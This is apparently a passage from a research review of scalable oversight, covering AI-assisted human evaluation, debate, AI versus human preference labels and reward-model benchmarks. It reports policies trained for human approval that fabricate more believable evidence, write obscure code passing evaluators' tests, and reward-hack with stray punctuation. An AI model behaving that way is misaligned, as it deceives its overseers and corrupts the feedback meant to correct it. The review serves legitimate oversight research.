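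Before training, the policy sometimes argued for one option and then drifted to the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence more believable. Its incorrect programs had typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training some passed all three to five of the student's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so students who couldn't follow the code relied on tests even more. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the more readable program from before training. The policy never saw the evaluators' tests, but what it learned by training against a proxy for human judgement also misled people.

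Students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the team trained policies with the true answers as the reward, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that errors in the reward caused the result, not reinforcement learning itself.

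In the reading task, evaluators had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which is too little time to read carefully. More than 40% of their verdicts were wrong at the start, little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues also list only the question and the two options as the policy's input, without the passage. The policy therefore had few ways to become more accurate, and the obvious way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively. The programming task avoids both problems, and people's false positive rate still rose by 18 points. However, the reward there was a fixed rule, not a learned reward model.

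### Critiques and conversation

Early studies of assistance were more encouraging. Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave people AI-written critiques of summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) gave people critiques of code written by a model called CriticGPT. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the two papers, the critiques helped people find flaws, but critics can also report problems that don't exist. Wen and colleagues credit Saunders and colleagues with testing their critiques on subtle, misleading errors, which most later studies of assistance did not do.

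A critic that reports more possible bugs will usually find more real bugs but also report more false ones. The effect on the labels depends on which errors the critic removes. Suppose 40 of 100 programs are faulty. An unaided reviewer misses 20 of the faulty programs and wrongly rejects 5 good ones. With a critic, the reviewer misses only 10 but wrongly rejects 15 good ones because of false bug reports. The reviewer makes 25 errors in both cases, but the false positive rate (the share of faulty programs accepted) falls from 50% to 25%, and the share of accepted programs that work rises from 73% to 82%. These labels are better for training, but overall accuracy would not show the improvement, and a count of bugs found would overstate it.

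In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people talk to a language model while answering difficult questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY and were about a story that was too long to read in the five minutes allowed. The assisted people did better than both unassisted people and the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

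Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answer to the rest. People who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly, and people who sent none did best.

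A person who copies the AI's answer whenever they don't know their own can outscore both the AI and themselves working alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the AI gets 60% right both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. The person alone scores 55% and the AI alone 60%. By copying the AI's answer whenever they don't know, the person scores 76% without assessing any of its answers. But if this person supplied reward labels, they would accept every wrong answer to a question they couldn't answer themselves. The advantage over the AI alone also disappears once the AI correctly answers every question the person can.

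The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more errors. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy, and few people could have known the answers without reading the story. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that conversation helps people judge.

### Over-reliance on the assistant

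Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer alone. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5, and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. GPT-3.5 was right on three of the four questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below GPT-3.5's 75%.

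Before the conversation, half of the participants had read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit. Those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Help that works mainly when the AI is wrong would be especially useful for a reward signal, because it would reduce false positives.

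Participants got the right answer in 72 cases where the AI's own answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or did both. Contradictions may be an unreliable cue once a policy has been trained for approval, since the arguments of Wen's policy became more consistent during training.

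The second experiment gave people more time and better ways to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions in similar subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The assisted group scored 73%, and the control group scored 74%. The assistance may have been too weak, since experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would guide a non-expert's research well. The list may also have distracted people from their own research.

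Participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after searching the web, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. When people found support for one of the AI's claims, they may have taken it as support for its conclusion. Participants in the second wave also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

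Another ten people did the same research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the assisted groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have moved the assisted participants' accuracy closer to the AI's, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

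Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in their review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Decision-making tasks tended to show losses, which is discouraging for labelling, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

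Over-reliance is worse for a reward model than carelessness because it makes the errors systematic. If three people are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time, and with seven people it is right 93% of the time. If they all copy an assistant that is right 75% of the time, the vote is right 75% of the time, however many people take part. Their agreement also makes the labels look reliable. A reward model would learn the assistant's mistakes as if they were human preferences. The risk is greater if the assistant and the policy come from the same model, as in Recchia's second experiment, because they probably make the same mistakes.

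### Debate before human judges

If people trust one AI too readily, a second AI that argues against it might give them a reason to doubt. In an early test, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used debaters who could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with an unopposed consultant, and more accurate with skilled human debaters than with weak AI ones.

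Khan and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with language models as debaters. They sampled several arguments at a time and kept the ones an AI judge found most persuasive. Human judges again did better with debate than with consultancy. Julian Michael explained in his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants made them less accurate. This result favours debate under some optimisation, although the arguments were selected to persuade an AI judge rather than the human judges.

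These two studies show that opposed experts can pass on information that a judge lacks. They don't show that the judge adds anything to an AI that has the passage and could answer the question itself. Michael and colleagues also warn that dishonest debaters may have strong strategies that their human debaters didn't find, and training might produce debaters that use them.

Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. If the AI instead chooses its own answer, a judge who always agrees scores as well as the AI does, which was 75% in Recchia's experiments. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten this second kind of consultancy with a modern frontier model. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, including Recchia, have since studied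 debate itself in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had no strong opinions beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) instead recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy in both groups, though it helped the mainstream group more. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong, confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate (20.0% against 9.9%). This favours debate because developers have more difficulty detecting and discarding wrong verdicts that judges are confident in.

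Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with 507 people and a strong debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers wrote questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology, including the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, for example that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed. In the basic debate condition, each person answered, read a short debate with three turns per side, and answered again.

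Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged the debates and that 15 more of them were right afterwards. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size. Debate probably helped people who started with false beliefs, but more than two in five of them still had the wrong answer afterwards.

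The AI alone did far better than the people. Carro and colleagues tested five commercial language models, chosen because they were weaker than the debater, and these models answered 84% to 93% of the questions correctly before seeing any debate. The comparison is unfair to the people, because the study was designed so that half of them began with a false belief. Still, a developer would have gotten more accurate labels for these questions by asking one of the weaker models. These models gained little from debate, and some became less accurate.

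Combining several people's verdicts raised accuracy somewhat. Individual verdicts in the debate and discussion groups were 61.3% correct after the debate. A simple vote reached 62.5%, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. Discussion after the debate made no difference. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75%, but left just 28% of the verdicts.

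A developer could train only on such confident labels, but confidence may stop being a useful signal once a policy has been trained for approval. On the reading task, Wen's evaluators marked more wrong answers as correct with full confidence after the model underwent RLHF than before. Carro's debaters had not been trained against their judges, so the study doesn't show whether confident verdicts would remain reliable after such training.

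### From better labels to a better reward

Nearly all of these studies measure the evaluators' verdicts without training a reward model on them. A reward model trained on the verdicts has to work without the assistant, and it might learn to recognise the flaws that the assistant pointed out, or only surface features that often accompany them. For instance, a critique that exposes a false claim doesn't give the reward model the facts it would need to spot the next one. Better verdicts are therefore a reason to expect a better reward model, but they don't measure its robustness.

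The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closest to linking the two. Their first reward model was trained on labels that Khan and colleagues had collected from people who judged answers without a time limit, with the help of arguments written by humans or GPT-4. The extra time gave no visible protection against errors by the people who judged the final outputs. Their false positive rate rose by 24 points, the same as with the Chatbot Arena reward model, and their overall error rate rose by 16 points, compared with 7 for the Chatbot Arena model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of careful labelling, because the two reward models differed in the amount and kind of their data and the people judging the final outputs had only three minutes. It also says little about debate, because the reward model scored each argument with nobody arguing the other side.

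Recchia and colleagues tried to teach an AI the skills of good evaluators. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of web research by the two best participants in their second experiment, had it produce similar records for 362 new questions, and then asked for its verdicts. It did no better than when they simply asked it the questions. In the first experiment, they showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations as examples to imitate on 72 new questions, where its usual accuracy was 75%. One participant's conversations raised this to 85%. Those conversations were unusually long, and Recchia and colleagues think they helped mainly by making the model reconsider its first answer, which telling it to think step by step might also have done.

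## Tests of reward models trained on human, AI and mixed labels

Researchers can compare label sources by having people and a language model label the same pairs of outputs, training a reward model on each set of labels, and testing both models. Most such tests measure only accuracy on fixed pairs. A few studies also trained policies against the reward models.

### AI labels in place of human ones

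In *Constitutional AI*, an influential early use of AI labels, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained one reward model on both human and AI labels. Humans supplied 135,296 comparisons of how helpful two answers were, and a language model supplied all 182,831 comparisons of how harmless they were. For each harmlessness comparison, the team gave the language model one of 16 written principles and used the probabilities it assigned to the two answers as the label. They then trained a policy against the reward model.

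Crowdworkers found the policy trained with AI labels significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels alone. But it also started from a model that had already learned from revised versions of its own harmful answers, whereas the other started from a plain pretrained model. The researchers also asked the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over answers that dodged the question, and suspect this instruction lowered the human-label policy's score, since earlier policies of that kind had often been evasive.

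The AI labels didn't prevent overoptimisation. With too much training, the policy became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues report that using 16 principles instead of one made the reward model more robust. When the labelling model reasoned before answering, its labels were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 kept the policy from learning more extreme responses. The evidence for these remedies is mostly qualitative.

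Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, isolated the effect of the labels better. They used about 92,000 existing human comparisons for summaries of Reddit posts, and more than 40,000 each for helpful and harmless dialogue. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, labelled the same pairs. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, because it tended to favour whichever answer came first. All the reward models and policies were versions of the smallest PaLM 2 model.

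| Task | Reward model's accuracy, human labels | Reward model's accuracy, AI labels | Policy's result, human labels | Policy's result, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

Accuracy here means agreement with held-out human preferences. For the first two tasks, the policy's result is how often people preferred its outputs to those of the model it started from. For harmless dialogue, the result is the share of answers that people rated harmless, which was 64% before training.

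The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on all three tasks, yet their policies did about as well on two and clearly better on the third. This may be partly because the test pairs came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model that learns the habits of one group of labellers will predict their other verdicts better, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better reward.

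Two prompts for the labelling model led to a similar mismatch. Labels from a simple prompt agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning agreed 78.0% of the time. The reward model trained on the simple prompt's labels was more accurate (77.9% against 74.2%), but the detailed prompt's labels led to the better policy. Even the smallest PaLM 2 model worked fairly well as a labeller. It agreed with people only 62.7% of the time and often picked the same position after the answers were swapped. The policy trained using its labels still beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons, which isn't significantly below the 71% for the large labeller.

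These results measure the quality of the policies near their best rather than robustness. For each run, Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints with high rewards and had a language model compare their outputs with the starting model's. They also read about a dozen outputs and kept the checkpoint that looked best. A reward model that fails soon after the policy peaks could do as well in this procedure as one that stays reliable. Policies trained with either kind of label often put stray full stops or spaces at the end of summaries, a sign of reward hacking, and the team removed these before the human evaluation. The policies also wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the win rates to 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels.

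Unaided people supplied both the human labels and the final evaluation, so outputs that mislead people would have been rated as good in both. The experiment shows that AI labels can replace human ones on tasks that people can judge, but it can't show whether they are better on tasks that people judge badly.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The policy trained with it beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI labels as a biased stand-in for human preferences. Collecting more of them reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged. Human labels should therefore be most useful on the pairs that the AI gets wrong, but those pairs are hard to find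 without having humans label every pair as well.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, tried to predict which pairs need human labels. They collected human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs, trained reward models on many mixtures of the two, and fitted a second model to predict how well each mixture would perform. They used its predictions to choose which pairs people should label. Reward models trained on the resulting mixtures beat those trained on only human or only AI labels by 7 to 13% on RewardBench, but by only 2 to 3% when picking the best of several outputs, a test that involves some optimisation. Prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels.

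In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a larger project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to guide the AI labellers. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs that passed their checks. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months, and humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs.

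The work had two stages. In the first, which covered about a million pairs, people labelled a "gold" set and language models labelled a "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and searched the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong. Several language models then labelled these pairs by vote, after reading up to eight similar examples that people had labelled. The team repeated this cycle eight times. The second stage involved no people. Two reward models, one trained on the gold labels and the other from the first stage, checked the original labels of the remaining pairs, and language models decided many of the cases where the labels looked wrong.

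The best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. In a test on an early version of the data, human guidance accounted for a good part of the improvement. Eight rounds of filtering with human guidance raised the average from 71.0% to 79.0%, while filtering without it reached 74.2%. When the team also reversed labels that appeared to be wrong, the averages were 83.0% with human guidance and 74.5% without it. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set didn't improve the model.

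A small experiment within this project is the most relevant to AI-assisted oversight. The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs with different amounts of help, and the team trained a reward model on each set.

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (the starting reward model) | 71.0% |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4% |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1% |
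| Also search engines and language models, under a strict procedure | 74.2% |

In this case, unusually, helping the annotators led to a better reward model. The model received no help when it scored the benchmark answers, so it had learned at least some of what the annotators gained from their tools. Annotators were also forbidden to leave the verdict to a language model, which may have limited the over-reliance seen in the studies of assisted evaluators.

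It is unclear how much of the 2.8-point gain over unaided labelling came from AI, because the annotators were given search engines and language models at the same time. The three conditions also used different pairs. Liu and colleagues had checked beforehand that reward models trained on the three sets differed by at most 0.6 points. A difference of that size makes the gain from unaided labels too small to interpret, but it doesn't explain the gain from the full procedure. In most of the benchmarks, the labels come from automatic or synthetic methods, so annotators who consult language models could agree with them more often without being more accurate.

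The project also measured how often different labellers agreed with its gold labels. On objective questions, language models alone agreed 75% of the time, people without AI tools 81%, and language models guided by similar human-labelled examples 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. People with access to AI tools made the gold labels, so the comparison with unaided people isn't neutral. The results still suggest that a fairly small number of careful human labels can correct much of what AI labellers get wrong, if the AI labellers see relevant examples.

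### Reward models that write a critique first

An ordinary reward model scores a new output without a critique. Some developers therefore train the model to write a critique first and base its score on that critique.

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained a reward model to critique an output before scoring it. They first fine-tuned the model to imitate a stronger model's critiques, then had it write its own critiques of all the training outputs, and finally trained it to predict preferences from the prompt, the output and its own critique. The second step matters because the model has only its own critiques when in use, and those contain mistakes that the stronger model's critiques don't. Compared with scoring without critiques, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 4.65 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion.

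The Chinese company DeepSeek added a step in which the reward model generates its own scoring criteria. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes the model, DeepSeek-GRM, as able to handle several formats. Given a question and some answers, it writes criteria suited to that question, criticises each answer against them, and gives each a score. Because the criteria may differ between attempts, developers can run the model many times and add up the scores, using another model to discard poor attempts. According to figures collected by Liu and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 88.5% on RewardBench in a single attempt and 90.4% with repeated attempts and the filter. On a test of objective correctness, the scores were 60.4% and 63.2%.

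These gains are smaller than those from better labels. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, which writes no critique, scored 90.3% and 70.5% on the same two tests. The models differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled comparison, but critiques probably won't make up for bad labels.

A critique can also be wrong even if the verdict that follows is right. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them whenever they pick the preferred answer. With only two answers to choose from, a model that invents a flaw will still be right about half the time by luck, and each time the training reinforces the invented flaw. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with critiques written by people. They had 12,000 pairs of answers with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. They trained a second model on the human critiques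 to list the key points a good critique should cover, then used it to produce such lists for the pairs that had no critique.

For a critique that covers $m$ points correctly, misses $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, the quality score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that covers three of five points and leaves out the other two scores 0.75. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of leaving it out, the score drops to 0.67. A wrong verdict earns a reward of 0 however good the critique, and a right one earns 1 plus a multiple of $q$. Li and colleagues report that their method did better than both training on verdicts alone and earlier uses of human critiques, on seven benchmarks and with base models of 4 and 12 billion parameters.

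The design is interesting for oversight because people correct the AI's reasons as well as its conclusions. But another language model converted the human critiques into lists of key points, so the human judgement reaches the reward model only indirectly. A policy trained against a reward model that writes critiques may also learn to produce outputs that get favourable critiques, and the benchmarks can't show this because they only measure accuracy on fixed pairs.

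### Style, harder tasks and weaker supervisors

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model judges answers by their content or their style. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, each written in several styles, from short plain text to long answers with headings and lists. The right answer has the more attractive style in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more attractive style in hard ones. Random guessing would be right half the time.

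| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

On the hard comparisons, the older Skywork model does worse than chance, so a policy could easily gain reward by formatting a wrong answer nicely. The 70-billion-parameter model does barely better than chance. Both new models, trained on the mixed labels that Liu and colleagues produced, are much less sensitive to style. They differ by 16 points on the hard comparisons, although they had the same training data and are about the same size. The choice of base model can matter as much as the labels, so comparisons of label sources are weak evidence unless they use the same base model.

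Reward models can also learn a preference for style from human labels. Liu and colleagues used the same procedure to train a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on about 100,000 votes by Chatbot Arena's users was the best at predicting human preferences (69.4%), but it averaged only 58.4% on RM-Bench. A model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels, was worse at predicting human preferences (64.4%) but much better on RM-Bench (71.8%). The model trained on HelpSteer3, whose labels come from human annotators, scored 65.5% and 70.4%, so the weakness isn't common to all human labels. It may come from quick votes by people who don't check the content. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and sizes, so these figures can only suggest an explanation.

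RewardBench 2, released in 2025, is a harder successor to RewardBench. The reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 84.1%, compared with 82.1% for the best earlier model that Liu and colleagues compared it with. It scored lowest, at 66.2%, on checking whether an answer follows precise instructions, where the older Skywork models scored about 40%.

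For tasks beyond human ability, a reward model would have to generalise from problems that people can judge to problems that they can't. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, simulated this with competition mathematics. They trained reward models on solutions to problems from the three easiest levels of the MATH benchmark, then used them to score solutions to problems from the two hardest. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with such a reward model reached 34.0% on a test set covering all levels. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% when the reward model chose among 1,024 samples per problem. The second result is encouraging for robustness, because choosing among so many samples would expose a reward model with large errors. However, the labels for the easier problems were reliable and the steps of a mathematical solution follow the same rules at every level,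 which may not be true of essays or research plans.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a large language model on labels from a much smaller one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The large model did much better than its supervisor on many standard language tasks, but improved less in reward modelling. With comparisons from the training of ChatGPT, it usually closed only about 10% of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and what it could achieve with true labels, and almost never more than 20%. For example, if the supervisor were right 60% of the time and the large model could reach 70% with true labels, closing 10% of the gap would bring it to 61%.

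A capable reward model therefore can't be relied on to overcome errors in its training labels, which is a reason to help the labellers. However, this result comes from plain fine-tuning, and a small model's errors may differ from people's.

### Errors that come from the labeller

A labelling model passes on its linguistic biases as well as its blind spots, and a policy can learn to exploit those biases, as Wang and colleagues note. The risk increases when related models have several roles. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when one language model writes training data for a student model and another judges the student's answers. The two can be the same model, one can be derived from the other, or both can belong to the same family. In all three cases, the judges tended to favour students trained on data from the related model.

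That study is about judges that compare finished models, but the same thing could happen in a comparison of label sources. If models from the same family label the training pairs and decide which policy is better, the policy trained on AI labels will have an advantage unrelated to quality. Liu and colleagues found that language models had strong and differing biases as labellers, so they combined the votes of several. They also tested their reward models on unpublished human judgements. Their best 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Testing on unpublished judgements guards against leakage but not against errors that people share.

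Influence functions, a technique from statistics, can help to find biased labels after the fact. They estimate how the reward model would change if one training pair counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, compute for each pair $d_i$

$$I(d_i) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

Here $\ell(d_i)$ is the loss on the training pair, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a small set of trusted pairs, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set, so the pair's label is suspect. For a language model, $H$ is too large to invert, so the team uses an approximation.

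One study used 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to test a method for finding wrong labels. The researchers reversed 6.56% of the labels in one version of the data to favour longer answers, and 4.17% in another to favour flattering ones. The method found the altered labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for the other scoring methods. It also did better than asking GPT-4o which answer was more helpful. People then checked the 100 labels in the original data that the method rated most suspicious and judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

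As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. The trusted pairs must also be free of the bias being detected. If the same language model labelled both the training pairs and the trusted ones, its mistakes would be consistent across the two sets and the method wouldn't flag them. When human effort is scarce, it may therefore make sense to have people label a small trusted set carefully and use the method to find bad AI labels. Min and colleagues tested only human and simulated labels, and didn't train a policy on the corrected data.

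### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Liu and colleagues trained two policies against each of four reward models, so the policies' results can be compared with the benchmark scores. The policy columns give averages over four tests of how well a model answers users' requests.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
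| None (starting policy) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, Llama, 8B | 93.1% | 69.1% | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma, 27B | 94.3% | 71.2% | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 4B | 93.4% | 77.8% | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 8B | 96.4% | 85.8% | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The four reward models rank in the same order by their average score on seven benchmarks as by the results of both policies. RewardBench alone gives a different order, with the older 27-billion-parameter model above the new 4-billion-parameter one. The older 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on RewardBench, yet training with it left the Llama policy worse than before. This is partly because RewardBench has become too easy. Liu and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80% to over 90%, results on other benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same.

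Four reward models from one developer are a small sample, and language models grade the tests of the finished policies. The scores cover only the end of each run, so they don't show where true quality peaked or how quickly it fell afterwards.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who built RewardBench 2, found that scores on it predicted the results of best-of-N sampling well but those of PPO less reliably. PPO results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model. This fits the weak correlation in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and the reversed order in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. A difference of ten points across several benchmarks is probably informative about the resulting policies, but a difference of two or three points often isn't. In the Skywork experiment, adding search and AI tools to human labels produced a gain of about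 two or three points.

No published study appears to have trained reward models on assisted and unassisted human labels for the same outputs and then measured how robust each model is as a policy optimises against it. The Skywork experiment varied the help people received when labelling, but for the resulting reward models it measured only their benchmark scores. Lee and colleagues trained policies, but compared labels from unaided people with labels from an AI working alone.

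## Small-scale experiments with simulated overseers

Testing how well a form of oversight works under optimisation takes far more judgements than people can give. Kenton and colleagues needed about five million calls to language models to compare several methods on nine tasks in 2024. Researchers therefore often replace the human judge with a weaker language model, or with a short program that has a known flaw, and choose tasks with answers they can check. They can then optimise a policy against this overseer as much as they like and see when true quality starts to fall. The drawback is that a small model or a program doesn't make the same mistakes as a person.

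### Debate and the accuracy of weak AI judges

In the 2024 experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 debated in front of four judges, ranging from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine tasks. But the consultant again defended the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who answers without help is a harder baseline to beat. When the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma, though judges did even better when they were given the article. On mathematics, logic and other questions with no hidden text, GPT-3.5 improved slightly with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 didn't improve significantly, and Gemma and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse than they did alone.

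Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI argued for the answer it had picked as correct. Without an opponent, it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones, which is a good tradeoff for a reward signal. But having the debaters pick the most persuasive of four arguments didn't make the verdicts more accurate, which the researchers consider a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method.

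Experiments with more recent models have given clearer results. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model (the proposer) solved each problem and defended its solution. The same model, acting as the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Consultancy used the same procedure without the critic.

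They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h+f+m}$$

where $h$ is the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly, $f$ the number of times it gave it incorrectly, and $m$ the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60% of solutions are right and a judge accepts everything, its accuracy is 60% but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, because it never gives the verdict "wrong".

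| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1, solution only | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Judge checks the solution itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% → 100% |
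| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% → 53% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three pairings, it also had a lead of at least 15 points over a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. The size of the gain over consultancy depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing was 7.3 points, because consultancy did better.

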